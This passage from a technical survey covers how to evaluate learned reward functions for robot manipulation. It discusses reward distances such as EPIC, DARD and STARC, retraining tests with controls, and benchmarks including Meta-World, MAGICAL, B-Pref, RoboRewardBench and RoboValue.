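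Averages can also hide poor performance on the failures that matter most. In the drawer task of Luo and colleagues, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but when the failure was an attempt that opened the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than guessing. The average stayed high because wrong-drawer attempts made up only 17% of the failures, and Robometer ranked successes above the other failures about 91% of the time. In a second version of the task, Robometer scored wrong-drawer attempts above successes more than half the time, yet its overall figure was still 81%.

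In simulation, researchers can also correlate the learned reward with the true one. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) did this for the two-joint arm in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*. A shaped version of the true reward and a reward learned from preferences had almost the same correlation with the true reward, about 0.73. But the policy trained on the shaped reward got a return of 78.4, close to the 82.4 from the true reward, while the policy trained on the preference reward got 32.8. Correlation didn't distinguish the two rewards because shaping lowers it even when the shaping is harmless.

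Correlating the returns of whole runs doesn't remove the effect of shaping if the runs start in different places, because shaping then adds a different amount to each return. For video reward models, researchers often correlate the score with elapsed time rather than with the true reward.

### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance that removes shaping before it compares two rewards. They called it Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It has four steps:

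1. Choose a *coverage distribution*, which is the set of transitions on which to compare the rewards and how often each one counts.
2. Convert each reward R into a standard form without shaping:
C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].
Here S, A and S′ are a state, an action and a next state drawn independently of one another.
3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over the coverage distribution.
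4. Convert it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

Rewards that agree perfectly have ρ = 1 and a distance of 0. Unrelated rewards have ρ = 0 and a distance of 0.71, and opposite rewards have ρ = −1 and a distance of 1. The distance isn't linear in ρ, so a correlation of 0.9 still gives a distance of 0.22.

The second step adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′ and subtracts the average reward for leaving s. Suppose the block is equally likely to be at the start, to the left of the wall, to its right or on the mark. As before, the spot to the left of the wall has a potential of 1, the others have 0, and γ = 0.9. Shaping adds 0.9 to the reward for moving from the start to the left. The three correction terms are −0.6975, −0.225 and 0.0225, which cancel the added 0.9.

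EPIC cancels shaping only when it depends on the state the block reaches. If a reward instead stores the 0.9 as a bonus for the action "push left", the bonus remains, so EPIC correctly gives a distance above zero to the reward that made the arm lean on the obstacle.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from using a learned reward is at most

16K‖R‖ × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K is large if the coverage distribution gives little weight to transitions that the optimal policies use. The bound holds for unseen dynamics too, provided that the coverage is adequate there. But it is very loose. With 20 states, 5 actions and uniform coverage, K can be as high as 2,000, and with γ = 0.9 the distance is then multiplied by 320,000‖R‖.

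In practice, EPIC did better than the bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards in Fu and colleagues' maze, then used them to train new policies in the same maze and in a version with the wall moved. They measured each learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, using transitions from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture of the two. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
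|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The four learned rewards kept the same order under all three distributions, and a small distance still predicted a good policy after the wall moved. The last row shows how the choice of transitions can mislead. This reward copies the true one but adds a false goal, worth more than the real one, in a part of the maze that neither policy was likely to visit. It looked almost perfect when tested on the expert's transitions. The mixture policy exposed the false goal because it sometimes got past the wall and then wandered. Testing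 a robot arm's reward only on recordings of skilled operators would be a similarly poor choice.

Coverage is also difficult in practice because the standard form uses transitions between all pairs of states, and most of these are impossible. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) note that a 10 × 10 gridworld has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400. In a small example with eight states, they applied random shaping 1,000 times and each time calculated the standard form of one reward, which should not change. With every transition available, its standard deviation was 0. It rose to 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. Their alternative, SRRD, averages over transitions closer to those in the data and was more stable.

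### DARD and STARC

The data used to learn a reward contains no impossible transitions, such as a block jumping across the table, so the learned reward's scores for them are arbitrary. The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) of Wulfe and colleagues reduces this problem by using a model of the dynamics to draw next states that are possible, or nearly so. On the two-joint arm, EPIC put the preference reward closer to the true reward (0.165) than a reward learned by regression (0.182), although the preference reward's policy got a return of 32.8 and the regression reward's policy got 82.3. DARD ordered them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the preference reward and 0.050 for the regression reward, but this gap is small for such a large difference in performance.

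DARD assumes that the dynamics won't change much after learning, which is awkward for a test of transfer. Wulfe and colleagues also found DARD unsuitable when neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards. This is common for robot arms, which move a tiny distance per step and often receive a smooth reward such as the negative distance to a goal.

STARC, short for standardised reward comparison, is a family of distances that also depend on the dynamics. One version replaces each reward with

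E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is drawn from the real dynamics and V is the value, under R, of some fixed policy such as a random one. Shaping by a potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so it cancels. Averaging over S′ also removes differences that don't affect any policy's expected return. For example, if a push leads to either of two spots with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 are equivalent to rewards of 0 and 2. The method then divides each reward by its size and measures the distance between the results.

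Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret. They measure regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, and the worst case covers any change of policy that increases return under the learned reward. A small distance is therefore sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret, up to constants that depend on the environment. EPIC gives only an upper bound on regret, and it can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically. Wulfe and colleagues prove no regret bound for DARD.

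However, the stronger guarantee applies to only one environment. Under the source dynamics, the reward that made the arm lean on the obstacle has a STARC distance of zero from the true reward, because the two rank all policies identically. The distance becomes positive only under the target dynamics. Anyone who uses STARC to test transfer should therefore calculate the distance in each target environment.

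In small random problems, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. These results depended on how size and distance were measured, and EPIC's correlation fell to 0.052 under different choices. Estimates in continuous environments are also rough. On the two-joint arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 2, between the true reward and a shaped version of it, when the correct distance was 0. Their estimate for the opposite reward was 1.71. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, but a fixed threshold for "close enough" would have been useless.

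*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) halves this scale so that it runs from 0 to 1, and gives 0.5 as the distance between unrelated rewards. This appears to be a mistake, because two perpendicular rewards of length 1 are √2 apart, which is 0.71 after halving, the same as for EPIC.

Computing any of these distances requires the true reward, so they are mainly useful in simulation. For a real task, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with one another and placing more trust in a group that agrees. But rewards learned from the same recordings may agree because they share a flaw.

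### Scoring a starting policy's mistakes

Luo and colleagues offer a test for engineers who plan to improve an existing policy, and it needs no reinforcement learning. The engineer runs the policy once to collect a set of attempts, labels each attempt by its outcome, and scores them all with the learned reward. If a type of failure scores above the average of the attempts it could replace, training with that reward will probably make the failure more common.

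In the drawer task, attempts that opened the wrong drawer scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.32 for all attempts, so the test predicted that training would make this error more common. In a second task, the arm had to stack a red cube on a wooden block while ignoring a similar cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so more wrong stacks mainly meant fewer right ones. Wrong stacks scored 0.67 and right ones 0.55, and training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts. With the cubes swapped, the test predicted no increase, and wrong stacks disappeared.

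The predictions were correct in all nine studies, and seven were made before training. The test took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Its main limitation is that it covers only mistakes that the policy already makes and that someone has thought to label. A policy that starts from scratch moves mostly aimlessly, so its first attempts are little help in predicting what it will do after a million steps.

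### The retraining test

Researchers often skip the retraining test, in which a fresh policy is trained on the frozen reward, and report only the results of the policy trained alongside the reward. In the maze experiment, the policies trained alongside the two AIRL rewards had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as those of policies trained on the true reward. Fresh policies trained on the same AIRL rewards in the same maze had returns of −27.3 and −30.7.

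McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied this kind of failure in rewards learned from preferences. In their main experiment, a program compared 2,000 pairs of clips of the simulated half-cheetah. The researchers varied how long the original policy trained during reward learning, from 1 million to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five fresh policies on each reward.

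More training improved the original policy but made the fresh policies worse, so choosing settings by the original policy's performance alone would have produced the least reusable rewards.

McKinney and colleagues attribute this to the mix of clips being compared. A policy that trains for longer between rounds of questions soon runs well, so most of the later comparisons are between two good runs. In the example they examined, the clips from the 8-million-step setting were concentrated at high true rewards, while those from the 1-million-step setting covered the whole range. A new policy stumbles at first, and a reward fitted mostly to good running may give it little guidance. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of the clips. A direct test would keep the original policy's training fixed and change only the mix of clips.

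Their second experiment used a gridworld with two rooms joined by a narrow gap, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original policy rarely left that room, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer one. When the reward was a single neural network, some fresh policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every fresh policy did at least as well as the original. Averaging the networks made almost no difference to the original policies.

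The proposed cause is that a neural network can give very high rewards to states it has never seen. Suppose the best state in the inner room has a reward of 10, but one network gives a corner of the outer room 12. A new policy that finds this corner will stay there. If the reward is instead averaged over five networks, and the other four give the corner 3, 1, 0 and −1, the corner's average is only 3, so the inner room still has the higher reward. Averaging would not help if all five networks made the same mistake.

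In a smaller gridworld, longer training did not harm the fresh policies, even though the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise after 400,000 steps. This result may differ from the half-cheetah's partly because the researchers calculated the optimal policy for the learned reward directly in gridworlds, so the reward did not have to guide an untrained policy.

These experiments used only synthetic preferences and simple true rewards, and no robot handled an object. The environment stayed the same, so new dynamics did not cause the failures. A reward that can't train a new policy in the source environment is unlikely to train one in a target environment.

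Passing the retraining test in one environment doesn't guarantee success in another. Gleave and colleagues give an example with three outcomes, adapted here to the block. The operator most wants the block on the mark, would accept it staying where it is, and least wants it on the floor. If the learned reward swaps the last two, a fresh policy still pushes the block to the mark and passes the test. But on a table where the mark is out of reach, the arm pushes the block onto the floor.

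### Controls

To tell a bad reward from failed policy training, the retraining test needs comparisons with the same algorithm, training budget and starting positions:

- *The true reward, optimised in the target*, shows what this training procedure can achieve there.
- *The learned reward, retrained in the source*, shows whether the reward can train a fresh policy at all.
- *The copied source policy, run in the target without further training*, shows whether the change was large enough to require a new policy.
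- *A random policy in the target* shows how often the task succeeds by chance.

The results can be combined into a normalised score:

(learned − random) / (true − random).

Suppose that after a wall on the tabletop is moved, a random policy gets the block to the mark 5% of the time, a policy trained on the true reward does so 85% of the time, and one trained on the learned reward does so 65% of the time. The score is (65 − 5)/(85 − 5) = 0.75. The table lists this result and four others, all invented, with the random policy always at 5%.

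| Likely explanation | True reward, target | Learned reward, target | Learned reward, source | Copied policy, target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward transfers, with some loss | 85% | 65% | 80% | 25% | 0.75 |
| The reward works only in the source | 85% | 15% | 80% | 25% | 0.13 |
| The reward cannot train a fresh policy anywhere | 85% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 0.13 |
| Policy training fails in the target | 15% | 12% | 80% | 25% | 0.70 |
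| The change is too small to test transfer | 85% | 80% | 82% | 78% | 0.94 |

Raw success rates should always appear beside the score, because the score alone can't distinguish the second row from the third and makes the fourth look like a success. In the fourth row, the denominator is only 10 points, and the copied policy did better than the one trained on the true reward, so the training budget or algorithm was inadequate. Interpreting the third row also requires assuming that the true reward can train a good policy in the source. If there is any doubt about that, it needs to be tested in a separate run.

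Researchers can also, with little extra work, score the policies trained on the true and learned rewards under the *learned* reward. If the policy trained on the true reward scores higher, the learned reward favoured the better behaviour but the algorithm didn't find it, so optimisation caused at least part of the failure. If that policy scores lower but does the task better, the learned reward favours the wrong behaviour. Tien and colleagues found the second pattern in all three of their arm tasks.

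If the policy trained on the true reward is optimal, 1 minus the score is the regret as a share of the gap in return between the best policy and a random one. But the policy trained on the true reward often isn't optimal. In the maze with the moved wall, training on the preference reward led to a higher return than training on the true reward, which would give a score above 1. This can happen when a learned reward gives more guidance along the way, or by chance.

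The learned reward also has to be the only source of information about the task. In the real-robot experiments of *RynnValue* (2026), a separate signal determines success, and the learned models only add potential shaping. In the simulated tests of Yang and colleagues, every method received the true success signal along with its learned reward. These experiments measure how much a learned reward speeds up learning, but not whether it specifies the task correctly.

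### Seeds, targets and kinds of change

Reward learning and policy training both involve chance, so a retraining test needs to repeat both. McKinney and colleagues trained 50 fresh policies at each setting, five for each of ten learned rewards. Because policies that share a reward are not independent, one option is to average the results for each reward and compare the ten averages.

Luo and colleagues trained five policies on Robometer's score and five on the simulator's measure of completion, and tested each on the same 512 starting conditions. The difference in wrong-drawer failures had a p-value of 0.008 in a permutation test, which measures how often shuffling the ten runs between the two groups would produce a difference at least as large. This is the lowest p-value a two-sided test can give with five runs per group. With three, the lowest is 0.10, however large the difference.

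Testing a policy only a few times adds more uncertainty. A success rate of 65% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points over 20 attempts and about 4 over 500. Extra attempts do not make up for having trained only one policy.

When there are several targets, the average score can hide a failure in one of them. Scores of 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.05 for five positions of the wall average 0.70, which could look like moderate success. The worst score better matches the definition of ε-transferability, which requires low regret in every target. But the lowest of several noisy scores is probably below that target's true score, so it is worth retesting that target with fresh seeds before reporting the result.

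Each kind of change needs its own result. If a test has nine versions with different friction and one with a new arm, a pooled score gives almost no information about how well the reward transfers to the new arm. The controls also have to be run separately for each change, since a longer arm may make the task harder even with the true reward. Success rates should appear beside counts of specific harms, because a test that checks only whether the block reached the mark will count a run as successful even if the arm broke a glass.

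### Finding out why a reward fails

Once a test has shown that the reward is at fault, a researcher can look for the inputs that cause the error. A *saliency map* shows how much the reward changes when each part of the input changes slightly. A *counterfactual input* is a scene edited to test an explanation, for example by removing the glass from the table.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, used both on a gridworld where an agent earned 1 point for covering a goal block. The saliency map showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the image after the move. Detecting that the agent had covered the goal should also have required the image before the move, which showed where the goal was. The researchers guessed that the reward was high whenever no goal was visible. When they removed the goal from the image, the reward was close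 to 1, and with many goals in view, it was negative.

A strange reward can still train a good policy. Michaud and colleagues moved this reward to a gridworld with two goals, where its values were clearly wrong, but a new policy trained on it did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The agent still earned slightly more for reaching a goal than for staying away. They point out that the reward would fail badly if the agent could remove the goals without reaching them. Saliency maps and edited scenes are therefore more useful for choosing which target to test next than for predicting the result.

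A reward model that takes instructions can be tested by changing the instruction instead of the scene. Luo and colleagues changed "middle drawer" to "upper drawer" and scored the same recordings again. Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle drawer, so its scores reflected whether a drawer was opened but not whether it was the one named in the instruction.

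## Benchmarks and what their comparisons show

Researchers usually take the tasks for a retraining test from shared benchmarks so that others can compare results. The benchmarks differ in what an experimenter can change between source and target, and in whether the published score measures a policy or the reward itself. The older ones are simulated and range from three-state problems to robot-arm tasks. Benchmarks for pretrained reward models consist mostly of videos of real robots.

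### Task suites for simulated arms

The manipulation results for PEBBLE, PEARL, ReCouPLe and FLORA come at least partly from Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for one simulated Sawyer arm. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Meta-World+* that every task uses the same 39 numbers to describe the scene and the same four to command the arm, so a reward learned on one task can at least be computed on another. Goal and object positions vary at random. In two standard sets, MT10 and MT50, a policy is trained and tested on the same 10 or 50 tasks. Two others, ML10 and ML45, hold out five tasks for testing. The score is the average success rate.

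Meta-World is convenient for studying new goals and tasks. It is less useful for studying new dynamics or robot bodies, because it has only one arm and its standard task sets don't vary friction or mass.

Robomimic is a smaller suite whose recorded demonstrations make it suitable for IRL. ManiSkill3 runs many simulations in parallel on graphics processors, which makes repeated retraining faster. Researchers who use these suites to study reward transfer generally have to make their own changes to the environment, as Hwang and colleagues did when they swapped the colours of the cubes in ManiSkill.

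### Two versions of the true reward

Simulated experiments often use the environment's built-in reward to label the comparisons, train the reference policy and score the result. McLean and colleagues found that Meta-World's developers had replaced its original reward functions, V1, with a new set, V2, without documenting the change.

The developers wrote the V1 reward for one pick-and-place task and adapted it to the others by deleting steps. V2 has a mostly separate formula for each task. Each formula combines soft geometric conditions, which are worth between 0 and 1, and multiplies the result by 10. On the pick-and-place task, the V1 reward for a single timestep can reach about 1,200, while the V2 reward is at most 10.

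Later papers compared success rates from one version with those from the other. The table gives MT10 results for three methods that train one policy on many tasks. The published figures come from one earlier paper, and McLean and colleagues produced the rest by running each method on both rewards.

| Method | Published | Rerun with V1 | Rerun with V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% |
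| PaCo | 85.4% | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% |

Soft Modularization was slightly ahead of MOORE when both used V2. MOORE's 17-point lead in the published figures comes from comparing its V2 result with Soft Modularization's V1 result. The MT50 result is less clear because McLean and colleagues report MOORE's V2 score as 65.3% in one table and 72.0% in another.

These experiments didn't involve learned rewards, but a change of this kind can do more damage when the built-in reward is used as the ground truth. Suppose a simulated person follows the Bradley–Terry model and compares two single steps whose rewards differ by a tenth of the maximum. On the V2 scale the difference is 1, so the person picks the better step 73% of the time. On the V1 scale it is about 120, so the person almost never errs. Two papers could therefore report the same benchmark and noise setting when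 only one of them tested noisy preferences.

The V1 and V2 reward functions differ in more than scale, so dividing V1 by 120 would not produce V2. V1 guides the gripper up to a height that clears any wall, so a method that recovered V1 perfectly would also learn its designer's preferred route. V1 also depends on whether the gripper has already closed on the object, which the current state may not show. V2 was designed to avoid both features.

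V2 was meant to let PPO learn all 50 tasks within 20 million steps, and PPO reached a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 of them. On the remaining tasks, a policy could fail even when trained with the true reward. The current release lets users choose either version, so a paper can state which one it used.

### Changing one thing at a time

Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, built a benchmark around controlled changes. A small robot with a gripper moves blocks around a two-dimensional workspace. There are eight tasks, such as pushing a block to the opposite corner or sorting blocks by colour. People demonstrate each task from a single starting arrangement, and the test versions then change one aspect at a time:

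- *Jitter* moves everything slightly.
- *Layout* rearranges the whole scene.
- *Colour* and *Shape* change the appearance of the blocks.
- *CountPlus* changes their number.
- *Dynamics* changes friction and motor strength.

A further version combines all the changes that apply to a task. The score runs from 0 for doing nothing to 1 for a perfect demonstrator. With ten demonstrations per task, Toyer and colleagues got these averages:

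| Method | Original scene | Jitter | Layout | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

Both methods handled new shapes but not new layouts, and on some tasks the robot made the same motion wherever the blocks were. Training on several tasks together often failed to help and sometimes made transfer to new colours worse, possibly because the policy was using colour to identify the task. A single average over the test versions would hide most of these differences.

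MAGICAL could test learned rewards in the same way, but the published results are for imitation policies. Toyer and colleagues also tried apprenticeship learning, an early form of IRL, but could not get it to work well on most tasks.

X-MAGICAL, which Zakka and colleagues derived from MAGICAL for XIRL, changes the robot's body instead. The true reward in its sweeping task is the fraction of blocks inside the goal zone. This reward doesn't depend on the body, so it stays correct for all four bodies. Any drop in performance after a change of body therefore comes from the learned reward or from policy training.

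Results on X-MAGICAL are hard to compare between papers because the set-ups differ. XIRL learned from images, with demonstrations from three bodies at once. *Learn what matters* (2022) replaced the images with a list of positions, used demonstrations from one other body in its main test, and doubled the training time because training had not converged. In that set-up, its method, UDIL, beat XIRL on every pair of bodies tested. *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions* (2023) used X-MAGICAL to test learning from recorded data, with 10,000 labelled steps from the gripper and videos of the other bodies.

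Much smaller tasks can isolate a single fault. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces a set of such tasks and tests maximum-entropy IRL, AIRL, GAIL, behaviour cloning and preference learning on them. In one task, the agent can take a safe route worth 1 or a shortcut that gives 1 or −100 with equal probability. An algorithm that assumes the expert can choose the shortcut's outcome may wrongly conclude that the reward favours the shortcut.

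The DERAIL task closest to reward transfer is InitShift. The expert starts at the root of a small tree of choices and always goes to the best of its four endings. The learner starts on the branch the expert never visits, so the demonstrations don't show which of that branch's two endings is better. Someone who compares the two endings can supply that information. Demonstrations leave the same gap when a glass appears only on the target table.

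DERAIL also exposed differences between programs meant to implement the same algorithm. In one pair of tasks, the agent can end the run early, and each step adds a point in the first task but subtracts one in the second. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the first task and did worse than random in the second, while a third succeeded only in the second. Comparing GAIL with another method on tasks of variable length could therefore give opposite results depending on the implementation.

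### Simulating the person who answers

*B-Pref* keeps the environment fixed and varies the errors of the person who compares clips. It has two walking tasks and two Meta-World tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. A program answers the questions in one of six ways:

- *Oracle*: always picks the clip with the higher return.
- *Stochastic*: follows the Bradley–Terry model.
- *Mistake*: reverses one answer in ten.
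- *Skip*: gives no answer if neither clip is good enough.
- *Equal*: calls the clips equal if their returns are close.
- *Myopic*: gives more weight to the end of the clip.

The myopic program multiplies the reward at step t of an H-step clip by 0.9^(H−t). In a 50-step clip, breaking a glass on the first step counts less than 1% as much as breaking it on the last.

The benchmark scores walking tasks by dividing the average return after preference learning by the average return after training on the true reward, and it scores arm tasks by success rate. PEBBLE did better than a PPO version of the method of Christiano and colleagues on most tasks, with large gains on the arm tasks. Both methods performed well with the oracle and with skipped or equal answers, but often did poorly with stochastic answers or mistakes. The answers came from programs that each made one kind of error, whereas people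 may combine several. The benchmark paper also lists transfer to new dynamics and new starting states among the topics it doesn't explore.

The table summarises what each test bed offers. Only X-MAGICAL has a standard score that comes from retraining in a changed environment, and the change it tests is a new body.

| Test bed | Changes it tests | Evidence it supplies | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
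| Meta-World | Goals, object positions, tasks | Built-in reward, from which a program can make comparisons | Policy's success rate |
| Robomimic | Whatever the experimenter adds | Demonstrations | Policy's success rate |
| ManiSkill | Whatever the experimenter adds | Simulator state and images | Policy's success rate |
| MAGICAL | Layout, colour, shape, number of blocks, dynamics | Human demonstrations from one scene | Policy's score from 0 to 1 |
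| X-MAGICAL | Robot body | Demonstrations by other bodies | Blocks swept into the zone by a new policy |
| DERAIL | One difficulty per task, including a new starting state | Optimal demonstrations or perfect comparisons | Policy's return, from 0 (random) to 1 (optimal) |
| B-Pref | Errors in the answers | Simulated comparisons | Return relative to training on the true reward, or success rate |

### Rating finished attempts

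Benchmarks for pretrained models usually score the reward directly. In RoboRewardBench, which Lee and colleagues released in January 2026 with their RoboReward models, the model receives an instruction and a video of a complete attempt, then rates the result from 1 to 5. The 2,831 videos show 14 types of robot, and a person checked each video's reference rating. The score is the average absolute difference between the model's rating and the reference rating, with each source of videos weighted equally, so lower is better.

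Of the 22 models, RoboReward 8B had the lowest average error, at 0.665, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691 and GPT-5 at 0.811. The smaller RoboReward model came fourth, at 0.845. For comparison, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2 if all five ratings were equally common.

The averages hide large differences between robots. Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 0.395 on one laboratory's videos, the lowest of any model, but 1.491 on another's. RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.394 on videos of a two-armed xArm. These differences are much larger than the gap of 0.026 between first and second place. RoboReward also had an advantage because its training videos came from the same collections as the test videos, although the tasks were different.

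Ranking reward models by average error can also favor the one that is worse for training. Suppose one attempt should be rated 4, because the block stops just short of the mark, and another should be rated 5. A model that rates both 5 has an average error of 0.5, but it gives the robot no extra reward for finishing the task. A model that rates them 3 and 4 has an average error of 1, but it is better for training if each attempt gets one rating at the end, because it rewards the better attempt more.

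Lee and colleagues have some evidence that a reward model's accuracy matters for training policies. They took reward models at different stages of training, used each to improve policies on three Robomimic tasks, and found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and the policy's final success. Because this comparison included poorly trained models, it is good evidence that a very inaccurate reward is harmful, but much weaker evidence that the first model on the leaderboard would train a better policy than the second.

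### Ordering frames and attempts

Liang and colleagues built two test sets for Robometer. RBM-Eval-ID contains unseen videos from the collections used in training. RBM-Eval-OOD ("out of distribution") contains 976 new recordings of five robots and human hands from three institutions. Three of these six bodies did not appear in Robometer's training data.

The comparison uses two main measures. *Value-order correlation* (VOC) is the correlation between a model's score and elapsed time in a successful video. *Kendall's τ*, the ranking score from Robometer's earlier results, compares failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. The table gives results on RBM-Eval-OOD.

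| Model | Correlation with time | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robo-Dopamine 8B | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| GVL | 0.21 | 0.19 |

When Robometer was trained on the same data as RoboReward (second row), it still led, but by less, so its lead comes partly from its larger dataset and partly from its training method. Robo-Dopamine was at a disadvantage because it normally receives an image of the goal, which Liang and colleagues withheld so that all models had the same information.

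A model can improve its correlation with time and still score poorly on ranking. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary VLM on videos of robot failures and corrections. Its correlation with time reached 0.73, compared with 0.65 for Robometer without fine-tuning, but its ranking score was only 0.10, compared with Robometer's 0.44.

### RoboValue

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what such scores miss. The benchmark has 15 simulated and 20 real tasks for two-armed robots, with 2,792 test recordings. Besides smooth successes, operators deliberately recorded uncorrected errors, successful and failed recovery attempts, tasks in which similar scenes recur, and the same steps done in different valid orders.

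The benchmark changes the robot and the scene separately while keeping the goals the same. The simulated tests switch from ARX arms to UR5e arms, and the real tests switch from an AgiBot robot to ARX arms. The new scenes differ in lighting, clutter and general appearance.

A "zero-shot" model receives no demonstration of the task, while a "one-shot" model receives one demonstration, recorded in the standard setting. The main measures are:

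| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Success discrimination | The share of success–failure pairs in which the success has the higher final score |
| Task grounding, other tasks | The share of successful videos whose score rises more under the correct instruction than under every instruction from another task |
| Task grounding, edited instruction | The same, against four versions that change the object, the action, the placement or a constraint |
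| Subtask identification | How much probability a separate language model gives to the correct current step after reading the model's description of it |
| Forward order (VOC) | The rank correlation between score and time in successful videos |
| Forward and backward order (Cycle-VOC) | The average of two correlations when a video plays forward and then backward: with rising progress in the first half and falling progress in the second |
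| Order with recurring scenes (Memory-VOC) | Forward order in long tasks where similar scenes appear at different stages |
| Failure timing | The gap between the true start of an error and the start of the largest fall in the score, as a share of the video's length |
| Recovery | The share of recordings in which the score moves in the right direction at every stage of an error and what follows |
| Stability | The net change in the score divided by the sum of all its rises and falls, times the share of the time in which it changes |
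| Consistency across solutions | (G − D)/(G + D), where G is the typical gain for a step and D is how much that gain varies between valid orders |

For example, if a score goes from 0 to 0.6, back to 0.4 and then to 1, the net change is 1 and the movements add up to 1.4, so stability is 0.71, ignoring some smoothing at the ends. If placing a cup adds 0.2 when the robot does it first and 0.6 when it does it last, G is 0.4, D is 0.2 and consistency is 0.33.

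The next table gives results in the standard setting, multiplied by 100. TOPReward's score is the probability that a VLM answers "yes" when asked whether the robot has completed the task. Flora was trained on ratings of partly finished tasks and individual steps. ProcVLM estimates progress through the stages of a task, and its one-shot version is further trained on the demonstration.

| Model | Success discrimination | Edited instruction | Forward order | Forward and backward | Recurring scenes | Recovery |
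|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 90.0 | 69.5 | 94.2 | 83.4 | 90.5 | 26.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4 | 46.7 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 89.8 | 32.5 |
| Robometer | 81.3 | 29.3 | 86.1 | 89.4 | 2.4 | 24.8 |
| TOPReward-32B | 59.8 | 25.6 | 93.6 | 25.3 | 90.7 | 16.0 |
| RoboReward 8B | 31.3 | 12.8 | 83.4 | 43.0 | 81.8 | 2.6 |
| ProcVLM, one-shot | 83.0 | 51.4 | 91.4 | 91.2 | 24.0 | 21.3 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 8B, one-shot | 86.4 | 1.2 | 93.1 | 93.7 | 18.8 | 38.8 |

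TOPReward-32B scores 93.6 on forward order but only 25.3 on the combined test, in which the video also plays backward. If the forward half scored about 94 again, the backward half must have averaged about −43, so the model's score tended to keep rising while the video showed the robot's work being undone. A score that simply rose with time would get 100 on forward order and 0 on the combined test. It would also get 100 on recurring scenes, so TOPReward's 90.7 there is not good evidence of memory. Flora and GPT-6.1 Sol are more convincing because they did well on both tests. Of the 23 other benchmarks and test suites that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 16 measure forward order and none includes the combined test.

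Robo-Dopamine separates successes from failures well, but it picked the correct instruction over the four edited ones only 1.2% of the time, often because it gave the correct and edited versions the same score. Its judgements seem to depend more on the demonstration than on the instruction. That could work for a new table or arm, but if an engineer changed only the instruction, the model would still reward the old goal. Robometer responded to the wording but often got the object wrong, which fits Luo and colleagues' finding that it rewarded opening the wrong drawer.

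All the models did badly on recovery. Guessing would score about 17 if rises and falls were equally likely at each stage, and the best result in the benchmark is 38.8. Flora's score fell after a failed recovery only 42% of the time. A policy trained on such a score could learn to make movements that look like corrections without fixing the error.

RoboReward 8B ranks first on RoboRewardBench but near the bottom of RoboValue's zero-shot ranking. The difference is partly due to RoboValue's scoring, which counts a tie between a success and a failure as a mistake. A model with only five possible ratings produces many ties. Liu and colleagues also gave RoboReward zero for stability and consistency because those measures don't suit discrete ratings. RoboValue's tasks are also longer, and RoboReward was designed for short ones.

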